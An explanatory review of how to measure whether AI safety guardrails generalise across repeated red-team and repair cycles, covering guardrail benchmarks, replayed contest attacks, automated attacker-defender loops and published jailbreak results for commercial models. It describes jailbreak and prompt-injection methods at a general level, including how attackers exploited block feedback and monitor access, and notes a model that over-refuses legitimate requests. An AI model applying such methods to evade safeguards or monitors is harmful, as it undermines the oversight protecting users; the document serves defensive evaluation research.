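*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, classifiers that label requests as safe or unsafe. It used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concludes that it generalises best.

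The public set also has far more harmless prompts than the new one, about 500 compared with ten. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will be right about harmless prompts, so its accuracy will be lower on the new set even if it detects harmful requests equally well in both.

Young's totals allow an estimate of how much the mix of harmful and benign prompts affects these results. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones, but it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its apparent failure to generalise comes from the mix. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones, so the mix explains almost none of its fall. By the same estimate, Granite-Guardian shows no clear fall, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts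 in either set.

Even Qwen3Guard's fall has several possible explanations. Its training data may have included the public prompts, as Young suspects, or the new prompts may just be harder. Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed, and it is debatable whether a guardrail should block all of them. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a guardrail may well be right to allow. No one revised the new prompts after seeing how the guardrails responded, so an adaptive attacker might do better still.

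### Replaying attacks from public competitions

Public competitions, such as the 2025 agent challenge run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute and the later contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, produce thousands of successful attacks. Researchers can replay a fixed set of these attacks on models that were not targets in the contest.

Replaying saved attacks on other models measures transfer, which is the share of attacks developed against some models that also work on others. Suppose the organisers of a contest keep 1,000 messages that beat model A. Most will work again on A, because the organisers chose them for having beaten it. If 300 of them work on model B and 100 on model C, C resists these particular attacks better than B. But the organisers can't conclude that B is safer than A, because nobody has tried to write messages that beat B.

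A frozen pool also keeps the contest's mix of attacks. Because the 2025 challenge rewarded repeated wins, a pool of every winning attack could contain hundreds of versions of one trick. A developer that blocked that trick would see a large fall in its replay rate. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting each technique once, or by reporting how many goals at least one attack in the pool achieves.

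Anyone can reuse a published attack, so replaying one gives a rough lower bound on what a well-informed attacker could achieve. On AgentDojo, for example, a fixed attack understated what attackers could do to GPT-5 Mini, although that attack was a template and did not come from a competition.

Like any public benchmark, a pool of attacks also loses value once developers train on it. Jain and colleagues have released the records of 18,422 matches from an open competition and a dataset for replaying attacks, which will be useful for comparing models that have not trained on them. Organisers can delay this loss of value by keeping part of a pool secret, but the secret attacks still come from people who were studying older models.

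### Attackers with unrealistic advantages

A developer might object that the attackers in these experiments know too much and have too many resources. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They say they want to find out whether a defence can be beaten, not how hard it is to beat. When they attacked filters, they also gave the search program the filter's confidence score, which a company could keep secret. A 90% win rate under these conditions does not predict how often ordinary criminals would succeed.

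But many of the attacks did not need these advantages. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a median of 14 queries for their first win with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The human participants won without being told about the defences. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about a hidden request, but on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat it 76% of the time with no information about the defence. Full knowledge of MELON raised the rate to 95%.

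The objection is stronger against the 71% that McKenzie and colleagues achieved. The computing was affordable, since a single high-end graphics processor could do it in 507 hours, or about three weeks. But each run against the input classifier took 1,024 rounds of 16 requests, which implies at least 16,000 queries, and the researchers made 20 such runs. A company that watches for accounts with many blocked requests would have a good chance of noticing.

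The attack also depended on knowing which component had blocked a message. Claude Opus 4's interface showed this at the time. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers make all refusals look alike.

To see what an attacker could do without this information, the researchers developed an attack on a simpler pipeline of their own and transferred it to the target. It succeeded 33% of the time, needed only 15 hours of computing, and sent the target 40 queries per request. To save time, they picked the most promising versions by testing them on the target's separate components, so an attacker without access to those components might do worse. They also expect this attack to fail against a classifier that checks an answer while the model is still writing it.

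A defence that attackers can eventually beat may still be worth having if it forces them to send thousands of suspicious messages, because the developer then has time to find them and close their accounts. An attack that needs only 14 messages leaves almost no time for this.

### Weak defences and deployed ones

Published prototypes may also be weaker than the safeguards on commercial products, though some of the twelve defences are commercial. Model Armor is a proprietary Google service, and the attacks on it targeted current commercial models. Shi and colleagues tested popular published defences on Gemini, so companies at least consider academic ideas for their own systems. McKenzie and colleagues report that attacking components separately also exposed vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. But they measured the 71% on their own pipeline, so it is weak evidence of how often the method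 would work on either product. Direct tests of commercial safeguards are better evidence.

Nasr and colleagues also selected the twelve defences themselves, so the failure of all twelve doesn't show that every defence would fail. They left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Instructions hidden in that material can't change the plan, so in most of the chosen scenarios the attack would have been certain to fail. Such designs suit a limited range of tasks and make agents less useful. But where they apply, their protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so the plan is as safe from a new kind of attack as from an old one.

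## Experiments that repeat attack and repair

The experiments on published defences changed the attacks but kept the defence fixed, whereas in real evaluation cycles both change. Some researchers now simulate a series of cycles in software. An automated attacker, usually a language model, tries to beat a defender. The defender learns from the attacks that worked, and the process repeats. Researchers can save every version of both and later test any attacker against any defender. A company can't do this with a human red team, because people can't go back to what they knew a year ago.

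### The cross-round table

Suppose the shoe shop runs three rounds. Attacker 1 faces the original model, defender 1. The shop then makes repairs, which produce defender 2 for attacker 2, and further repairs produce defender 3 for attacker 3. The win rates are 30%, 20% and 10%. The shop has kept all the messages from each round, so it sends every set to all three versions. A cross-round table has a row for each round's attacker and a column for each round's defender:

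| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Attacker 2 | 38% | 20% | 7% |
| Attacker 3 | 45% | 28% | 10% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the fresh-attack rates, because each attacker there faces the defender from its own round. The cells above the diagonal show replay rates, which measure how old attacks do against repaired versions. The cells below show how newer attacks would have done against older versions.

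The attacks are the same along each row, so a fall in the win rate from left to right must come from the defender, while any change down a column, where the defender is the same, must come from the attacks. In this table the attackers improved, since the third set of messages would have won 45% of the time against the original model, but the defender improved more.

But the same three fresh-attack rates could also come from this table:

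| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 30% | 28% | 27% |
| Attacker 2 | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Attacker 3 | 12% | 11% | 10% |

In the second table, the repairs did almost nothing, and the win rate fell because the attackers got worse. The shop can split the 20-point fall into two steps by changing the attacker first and then the defender. In the first table, changing the attacker raises the win rate by 15 points (30% to 45%), and changing the defender lowers it by 35 (45% to 10%). In the second, changing the attacker lowers it by 18 points, and changing the defender lowers it by only two. The size of each step depends on the order. If the defender changes first in the first table, the win rate falls by 26 points and then rises by six, but the repairs still account for the overall fall.

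If the repairs blocked only the recorded messages, the safeguards would not generalise at all. Every cell above the diagonal would be zero, and the diagonal would stay at 30%.

Replaying saved messages can give misleading results below the diagonal. A message tuned to defender 3 may fail against defender 1 simply because it was written for a different target. If the attacker is automated, researchers can instead rerun it and let it write new messages for each defender. The cells above the diagonal then measure an old attacker's success with new attempts, not a replay rate, so researchers need to state which method they used.

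### Repairs to a list of rules

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for part of such a table. The defender is a guardrail that uses written rules to screen requests to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model chosen partly for its weak built-in safety. The attacker gets up to 30 attempts at each harmful request. Another language model then adds more general rules based on the messages that worked, and the researchers check the new rules against harmless requests. Nobody retrains a model, and the attacker keeps no memory between rounds.

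Over four rounds, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded fell from 100% to 55%, and the average number of attempts per successful attack rose from 1.50 to 11.09. This average leaves out the requests on which the attacker failed, so it understates the extra effort. Because the attacking program stayed the same, the fall in its success rate is better evidence of stronger rules than a similar fall against a changing human team would be. But the rules may have improved mainly at catching the kinds of attack this program produces.

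Their cross-round measure, Cross-Round Defense Efficacy, is the share of successful attacks from one round that a guardrail from the same or a later round blocks. This share rose for attacks from every round, so new rules did not undo the effect of old ones. But every figure comes from replaying attacks against a guardrail that already contains the rules written in response to them, even when the round numbers match. The measure therefore shows that repairs last, but it does not include tests of later attackers against earlier guardrails, which would show whether attackers have improved.

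Huang and colleagues also tested the first and last guardrails outside the loop, on prompts from four public benchmarks. The share blocked rose from 96% to 99% on JailbreakBench and reached 100% on AdvBench. They call this strong generalisation, but the first guardrail already blocked nearly everything on JailbreakBench, and a gain of three prompts in a hundred could easily be luck. These fixed prompts were also a much easier test than the loop's own attacker, which still succeeded on 55% of requests in the last round. That round tested the guardrail before its final update, and the researchers report no fresh attacks on the final version.

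A second experiment showed that a win rate can also fall because a repair breaks the service. Software agents repaired ten known faults in a pharmacy program. In a comparison system without an opposing attacker, up to 60% of the test cases counted as defended only for this reason. When an attacker supplied reports on each fault, the repairs broke nothing.

### Thirty attacks in a row

In *ACEA*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) use "round" to mean a single attack, so a thirty-round run is more like one evaluation cycle than thirty. Their platform gives each side hints based on earlier rounds but doesn't retrain any model. The target is a chatbot that holds invented secrets, much like the shop's discount codes, so the judge can check a suspected leak against a list of them.

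When the defence blocks an attack, the platform still generates the target model's answer and scores it without delivering it. Researchers can therefore tell a strong defence from a weak attack within a single round. In one run, the target model refused all thirty attacks unaided, which made a deliberately minimal defence appear to have stopped them even though it had blocked none.

The attackers' win rate ranged from 0% to 70% across combinations of defence and target model, and the choice of target made the most difference. The weakest defence lost 70% of rounds with one target and none with another. A developer who replaces the underlying model between cycles could therefore mistake an improvement caused by the new model for an improvement in its guardrail.

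Three repeats of one pairing gave win rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If every attempt had independently had the average 13% chance of winning, a run of thirty attempts would have no wins about 1.4% of the time. The runs therefore probably differed by more than luck in individual attempts, yet most other results come from a single run each. Shen and colleagues report no cross-round table. They connected an independently published attacker, but the defences it faced had not been through a series of repairs, so this couldn't test whether repairs generalise.

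### OpenAI's self-play attacker

In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained attackers and defenders simultaneously on a much larger scale, using self-play reinforcement learning. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack that works, and a defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. The attacker can test and revise its message before submitting it. The training focused on prompt injection and used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

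In a smaller experiment with the same method, the attacker's win rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to stop one strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Someone who measured only during a drop would have seen an improvement that didn't last.

Wallace and colleagues also ran saved attackers against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers had higher win rates against nearly every defender. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and was more likely to settle on a few strategies, though they give no figures for that comparison. Self-play against a single defender often narrowed the attacks too, so the full system uses many defenders with different weaknesses.

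OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on material kept out of that training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks, one dataset from each area of work, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case. GPT-Red's new attacks in scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe succeeded less than 4% of the time.

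The 4% is a success rate for fresh attacks, but they came from the same attacker that supplied GPT-5.6's training attacks. An unrelated attacker might succeed more often. After the researchers corrected one grading mistake, GPT-5.6 also resisted every recorded human attack from the contest, but these were replays of attacks written for older models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

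### How attackers lose variety

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how much variety an attacker loses as it learns. The attacker was a medium-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and the defender was the smaller Phi-4-mini. In each round, the attacker trained twice, rewarded only for success, and the defender then trained once on the attacks that had worked.

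The measure, Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), starts with eight attacks on the same forbidden behaviour. A separate program, called an encoder, turns each attack into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together. Tava averages the distance between every pair of attacks, adds up these averages over all the behaviours, and divides by the same total for the untrained attacker:

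ADR = total average distance after training ÷ total average distance before training.

An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as varied as before, and 0.75 means their spread has fallen by a quarter. In one run the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, giving an ADR of 0.60.

Before training, Tava set a criterion for reduced diversity. The whole 95% interval for ADR had to lie below 0.75, and the attacker had to have become clearly more successful. Tava checked three runs at three points, with these results:

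| Round | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.18) | 0.84 (0.77 to 0.93) | 0.79 (0.71 to 0.87) |
| 8 | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.754) | 0.77 (0.69 to 0.88) | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.89) |
| 12 | 0.63 (0.57 to 0.70) | 0.61 (0.54 to 0.68) | 0.63 (0.57 to 0.70) |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. Run 1 missed it by 0.004 at round 8, although its ADR was already 0.67. Its diversity then partly recovered, with ADR rising from 0.66 to 0.83 over two attacker updates, before falling again. A single check could have given either answer, depending on its timing. Tava decided to stop after seeing that the latest intervals in all three runs were below 0.75, so the final results look more certain than they are.

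The attackers became much more successful as their variety fell. Before training, their first attack on a behaviour beat the original defender at most 4% of the time. By round 12, it did so 58% to 85% of the time.

Part of the measured loss of variety may come from length. The attacks grew longer, and even before training, longer texts tended to have smaller distances between them. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ADR values were 0.68 to 0.72. Variety still fell, but all three intervals extended above 0.75, so the drop may have been less than a quarter.

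### The comparison with a frozen defender

Repairs might cause this narrowing, because each one removes some of the attacks that still work. Tava (2026) tested this in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* by comparing three runs. In the first, the defender trained after every second attacker update, as before. In the second, the defender stayed frozen. The third kept the defender's training but halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the attacker.

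| Run | ADR after 12 attacker updates | ADR after 24 attacker updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender trained | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Defender trained, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacker facing a frozen defender lost variety sooner, so the loss did not require repairs. By the end, the first two runs had nearly equal variety. Tava concludes that training the defender delayed the loss by about six updates but did not prevent it.

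The timing is less certain than the final result. Each condition had only one run, and the first two conditions had identical settings until after the second update. By then, their ADR values already differed by 0.16 through chance alone. But at 12 updates, the frozen run's ADR was also well below that of all three runs from the earlier study, which were between 0.70 and 0.76.

A fixed threshold can miss a loss of diversity. The third run lost about 30% of its original spread, but its final ADR of 0.705, with an interval of 0.631 to 0.782, did not meet the criterion for reduced diversity.

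Tava suggests that the reward may make attacks more alike. At all 72 updates in the three earlier runs, successful attacks on a behaviour were more alike than the full set of attacks. Rewarding success probably makes similar attacks more common in the next batch, and the process repeats. Tava did not test this explanation by changing the reward.

### When a falling win rate comes from repetition

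Near the end of the run with a trained defender, about 85% of the attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with this opening won 62% of the time and the others won 52%, for an overall win rate of about 60%. If a repair blocked every attack with this opening and changed nothing else, the overall win rate would drop to about 8% (0.15 × 52%). The developer could report a large improvement, although an attacker who avoided the opening would still win about half the time.

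If only 20% of the attacks had used the opening, the same repair would have left the win rate at about 42%. The safeguards would be equally strong in both cases, and only the variety of the attacks would differ.

This hypothetical calculation shows how large a misleading fall in the win rate narrow attacks could cause, but nobody has yet demonstrated such an effect in these loops. In Tava's experiments, the attackers kept winning while the defender trained, perhaps because each of the defender's updates was small.

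The cross-round table might not reveal that an attacker is repetitive. Such an attacker can still beat older defenders easily, as Tava's did, so the win rates would rise down the early columns just as they do when attackers improve in every respect. A developer therefore needs to measure the variety of attacks as well as their success, and the choice of measure matters. In Tava's second study, a measure based on shared three-word sequences stayed almost flat while ADR fell by nearly half, because the attacks had the same opening but otherwise used different words.

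### From laboratory loops to real cycles

These experiments can show why a win rate changes. Researchers can also repeat an entire series from a new random start, which would give the independent series that a company has no time to produce. They have done little of this so far. Tava's first study had three runs, and the second had one for each condition.

The numbers are harder to apply to commercial products. Apart from OpenAI's study, the repeated repairs involved small models or lists of rules. A larger model might learn a broader lesson from the same repair, but a more capable attacker might also find a subtler way around it. Tava used only single-message attacks, whereas people can build up an attack over a conversation.

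Tava's attackers also learned only from an automated judge's verdicts. No person checked these verdicts, so Tava can't show whether the dominant attacks exploited a weakness in the defender or a bias in the judge.

The biggest difference from real systems is where the attackers come from. In each loop, every attacker is a version of the same model or program, so the fresh-attack rate measures how well repairs hold against new attacks from that same source. Real systems also face newcomers who bring methods from elsewhere. Researchers could simulate these newcomers by keeping an unrelated attacker out of training, letting it adapt to every saved defender, and adding its results to the table as a row. None of these studies reports such a row.

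## Repeated tests of released models by the UK AI Security Institute and developers

Unlike the models in the repair experiments, commercial models face outside attackers. The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several developers, often before release, and tells the companies what it finds. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," says Davies, who leads the institute's red team, in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The published results of these break-fix cycles are much less detailed than those from the laboratory. They usually consist of a time, a statement of whether the attackers succeeded, and a sentence or two about repairs.

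### Ten minutes and seven hours

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares tests of safeguards against biological misuse on two models, which it calls A and B, released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break model A's safeguards with a publicly known attack, which then worked on 98% of the harmful requests. Breaking model B's safeguards took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak, which worked on 89%. The institute rounds the increase in time to 40-fold.

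The institute links this progress to extra layers of safeguards at several companies, including new safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

However, the two times measure different tasks. The expert used an attack that someone else had invented against model A, but had to invent a new one for model B. If inventing a new attack on model A would have taken two hours, the effort needed for a new attack rose by a factor of only 3.5, and the rest of the 42-fold increase came from blocking a publicly known attack. Blocking it is worthwhile because most attackers will start with public methods, but a developer can do so without making the safeguards any better against unfamiliar attacks.

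The institute also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test doesn't check whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. It expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system can still be bypassed in some way, but describes the progress as "huge strides".

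### An interval for the 40-fold figure

The comparison is based on one attack time for each of two systems. To see how much luck could matter, suppose that an attacker has the same chance of success in every minute of searching. Search times then follow an exponential distribution, in which very short and very long searches are both common.

Let μ_A and μ_B be the average times for the two models. Under this assumption, if each observed time is divided by its own model's average, the ratio of the two results exceeds any positive number *x* with probability 1 ÷ (1 + *x*), so it lies between 1/39 and 39 in 95% of cases. Since the observed ratio was 42, the 95% interval for the true ratio μ_B ÷ μ_A runs from 42 ÷ 39 to 42 × 39, or about 1.1 to 1,600.

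The data only just rule out that the two models were equally hard to break. If they were, one would still have taken at least 42 times as long to break as the other in about 4.7% of such comparisons.

The interval depends heavily on the exponential assumption. An expert who works through a list of methods makes progress, so search times probably vary less than an exponential distribution implies. If their standard deviation were half the average (a gamma distribution with a shape of 4), the interval would shrink to between 9 and 190. But experts differ in skill, which would widen it. Also, "over seven hours" is only a minimum.

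More successes would help a great deal. The table uses the same exponential assumption and ratio of 42, but for a hypothetical case in which several people had each broken both models independently.

| Independent successes per model | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1,600 |
| 3 | 7 to 240 |
| 5 | 11 to 160 |
| 10 | 17 to 100 |

The choice of models also matters. Ten equally strong systems form 45 pairs, and on the same assumption, about two of those pairs would differ by a factor of 42 or more through chance. If the institute chose its pair because the contrast was striking, the interval above is too optimistic. Even a precise ratio for one pair would not establish a trend, for the reasons given earlier about short series.

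### Differences between providers, requests and access

The AI Security Institute reports three further comparisons of how long an expert needed to develop a strong universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, this took 30 minutes on one provider's recent model and more than ten times as long on another's. On a single model, a jailbreak for biological requests took five hours and one for other harmful requests took ten minutes. Developing a jailbreak took 20 minutes for a model with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model.

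The second comparison matches the times Davies gave, and its 30-fold gap on one unchanged model is nearly as large as the gap between models A and B. Protection also varies within a category. The institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Open-weight models fit poorly into a series of evaluation cycles. Users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer can't fix copies that other people already have.

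The institute found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their resistance to attack, although more capable models might be expected to recognise tricks better even without extra safeguards. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks selected from the 2025 agent contest. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability account for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and it would take roughly 40 models to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero. The test also used recorded attacks, not adaptive ones.

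The UK AI Security Institute thinks a model's resistance to attack depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into its defences. It says a more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if the model understands a language or an encoding that a weaker monitor does not. A developer that replaces its model between evaluation cycles but keeps the old monitor could therefore lose protection it had already tested.

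### Successive OpenAI models

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company has strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse with each launch since February 2026. Its system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's tests and risks, describe the results of red-team attacks on three of the models launched in that period.

| Model and date of system card | Attackers | Result | Repairs |
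|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Universal cyber jailbreak after six hours | Several updates, which the institute could not verify |
| GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, several rounds | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI "worked to reproduce and mitigate" them |
| GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | Four private organisations, over a month | Findings, with no published count | All mitigated before launch |
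| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's automated searches | Further jailbreaks | Mitigations added, with testing to continue |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Four private organisations | None that met the criteria | None required |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak that obtained forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. But the version it gave the UK AI Security Institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked.

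OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external campaigns. This test replayed known jailbreaks, so the result covers only those attacks.

The institute red-teamed GPT-5.6 in repeated rounds, with OpenAI working on repairs between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the institute found universal jailbreaks "in all rounds thus far". The institute often developed them within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact on public benchmarks. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI says it worked on the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but does not say it fixed them all. The institute expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

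These rounds are unusually direct evidence about generalisation because the same team kept returning after repairs. If any repair had made the safeguards hold against unfamiliar attacks by this team, the next round should have ended without a universal jailbreak, but the team found one in every round that followed a repair.

OpenAI gave the institute "grey box" access, meaning partial inside knowledge of the defence, which ordinary attackers lack. The institute could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. McKenzie and colleagues did much worse without similar information, so an outsider attacking GPT-5.6 would probably need more time. The extra access may also have cancelled out the effect of stronger safeguards, so the six hours for GPT-5.5 and the "hours" for GPT-5.6 don't show whether attacking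 became harder.

OpenAI's own automated search used computing equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 processor for over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbreak barely weakened the model, which solved 83.0% of tasks with it and 83.6% without it. With the initial safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of tasks with the jailbreak, and after further repairs it solved none.

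The fall from 10% to zero is another replay result, because it covers only the attack that had guided the repairs. The institute's experts kept finding jailbreaks within hours.

### Known techniques against GPT-5.6

Three weeks after the GPT-5.6 card, FAR.AI published results that at first seem to contradict the institute's. Its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They ran these against four models in five areas of risk, including biological and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

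They found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the 1,000 random attacks are a fair sample of such combinations, the rule of three implies that less than about 0.3% of the combinations would work on either of the last two models.

The two sets of results are consistent, because FAR.AI recombined public techniques while the institute developed its own attacks and had inside information. FAR.AI presumably also tested the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with the latest repairs in place. Its result is good evidence that familiar kinds of attack now rarely succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and the test was not trivially easy to pass, since many attacks succeeded against two rivals. But the institute's rounds show that resistance to familiar techniques did not extend to new ones.

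### Old, varied and new attacks on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests that correspond to the three claims a developer might make after a cycle. OpenAI first reran jailbreaks previously reported for cyber misuse, which produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It then tried systematic variations on established attacks, which also produced no successful exploits. Finally, it searched for new techniques and found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits.

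This is the pattern one would expect if repairs had stopped the known attacks and their close variants but had not generalised to new kinds. However, OpenAI judged the known attacks and their variants by whether they produced working exploits, and describes the new ones only as having obtained assistance. Some of the new jailbreaks might also have failed under the stricter test.

The four private organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. That is fewer than for GPT-5.6, but the criteria and the testers' access had both changed, and either change could have lowered the count. For GPT-5.6, testers first looked for forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI then used longer benchmarks to decide which attacks mattered most. For Astra, a jailbreak had to extend what the model would do beyond OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI then checked how much it weakened the model.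 OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 testers could read the monitor's reasoning, whereas it describes access for Astra as "controlled", with feedback on which stage had blocked a message.

The computing budgets aren't comparable either. OpenAI reports 200,000 processor-hours for one measured part of its automated red-teaming of Astra. That figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its attackers had become more efficient.

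An industry standard for severity might make such counts easier to compare. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic. The draft scores a jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of cyberattack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The capability score is relative to what attackers can already do with existing models and tools, so the same jailbreak's score could fall from three to one in a year because those tools had improved. A developer could then report falling severity over several cycles even if its guardrails had not improved.

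### Refusal rates on prompts that beat earlier models

Before launch, OpenAI highlighted that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the OpenAI system card, automated attackers had written these prompts specifically to break earlier models. The older models therefore had low refusal rates by design, and the gap overstates how much better Astra would do against attacks written for it.

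The test provides some evidence about generalisation, because half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI gives only combined rates, but these are enough to calculate a minimum for the unfamiliar half. With a combined rate of 91.5%, Astra would have refused 83% of the unfamiliar prompts (2 × 91.5% − 100%) if it had refused all the familiar ones, and more if it had not. The last column below gives this minimum for each category, ignoring sampling error.

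| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Lowest possible rate for Astra on the held-out attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

Even at these minimum rates, Astra's training clearly helped against fixed prompts from an attacker it had not trained on.

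OpenAI also tested Astra against adaptive attackers that could change approach during a conversation. It had kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the training attackers. Astra resisted these better than earlier models did too, which OpenAI calls "promising evidence of robustness generalization". This is a better test than the fixed prompts, and the improvement is probably real. But the attackers came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, so they may leave out some kinds of attack that OpenAI has overlooked.

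All these rates are for the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product. SecureBio, a separate organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests (95.3%, compared with 99%), so some of the gain may have come from refusing more requests of every kind.

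Later releases can have weaker guardrails. On 22 September, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card. Both refused less often than Astra in all five categories. Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber prompts and Luna 87.5%, though OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. A plot of OpenAI's results by release date would show a fall after Astra, even though OpenAI had not weakened Astra.

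### Anthropic's bounties and outside tests of Claude

Anthropic's record consists mainly of programmes that pay outsiders to attack its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared two of these programmes. Attackers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in the first design and five in the second, at almost the same rate per query. If they found vulnerabilities independently and at a steady rate per query, a calculation similar to the one for the 40-fold figure gives a 95% interval for the second design's rate of about a sixth to ten times the first's. Seven vulnerabilities are too few to tell whether the redesign helped, however many queries the attackers made.

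The first programme produced one universal jailbreak and the second none. That difference could just as easily be luck, and experts outside the programme did break the second design. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced its own automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both withstood all of FAR.AI's recombined public techniques. According to The Indian Express, however, the UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude. Both companies' safeguards therefore seem to stop most published methods, but specialists have broken both by developing new ones. The evidence doesn't show which company's safeguards are stronger, because no outside team has published how long it took to develop new attacks on both under the same conditions.

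### Why delay has value

An attacker who eventually wins may still have lost valuable time. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes *F* days, and the developer then takes *R* days to notice and fix it. If the attacker starts looking for another only when the old one stops working, they have a working jailbreak for *R* ÷ (*R* + *F*) of the time.

| Time to find a jailbreak | Share of time with one, if repairs take 7 days | Share of time with one, if repairs take 1 day |
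|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 88% | 50% |
| 42 days | 14% | 2% |

None of these repairs generalises, because the attacker always finds another way in. But when finding one takes 42 times as much effort, the share of time the attacker has access falls from 88% to 14%, and faster repairs reduce it further.

The benefit depends on the developer noticing the attack. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly, *R* could be months. A patient attacker could also find a second jailbreak before the first one fails. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, *F* falls to almost nothing for everyone else until the developer repairs the vulnerability.

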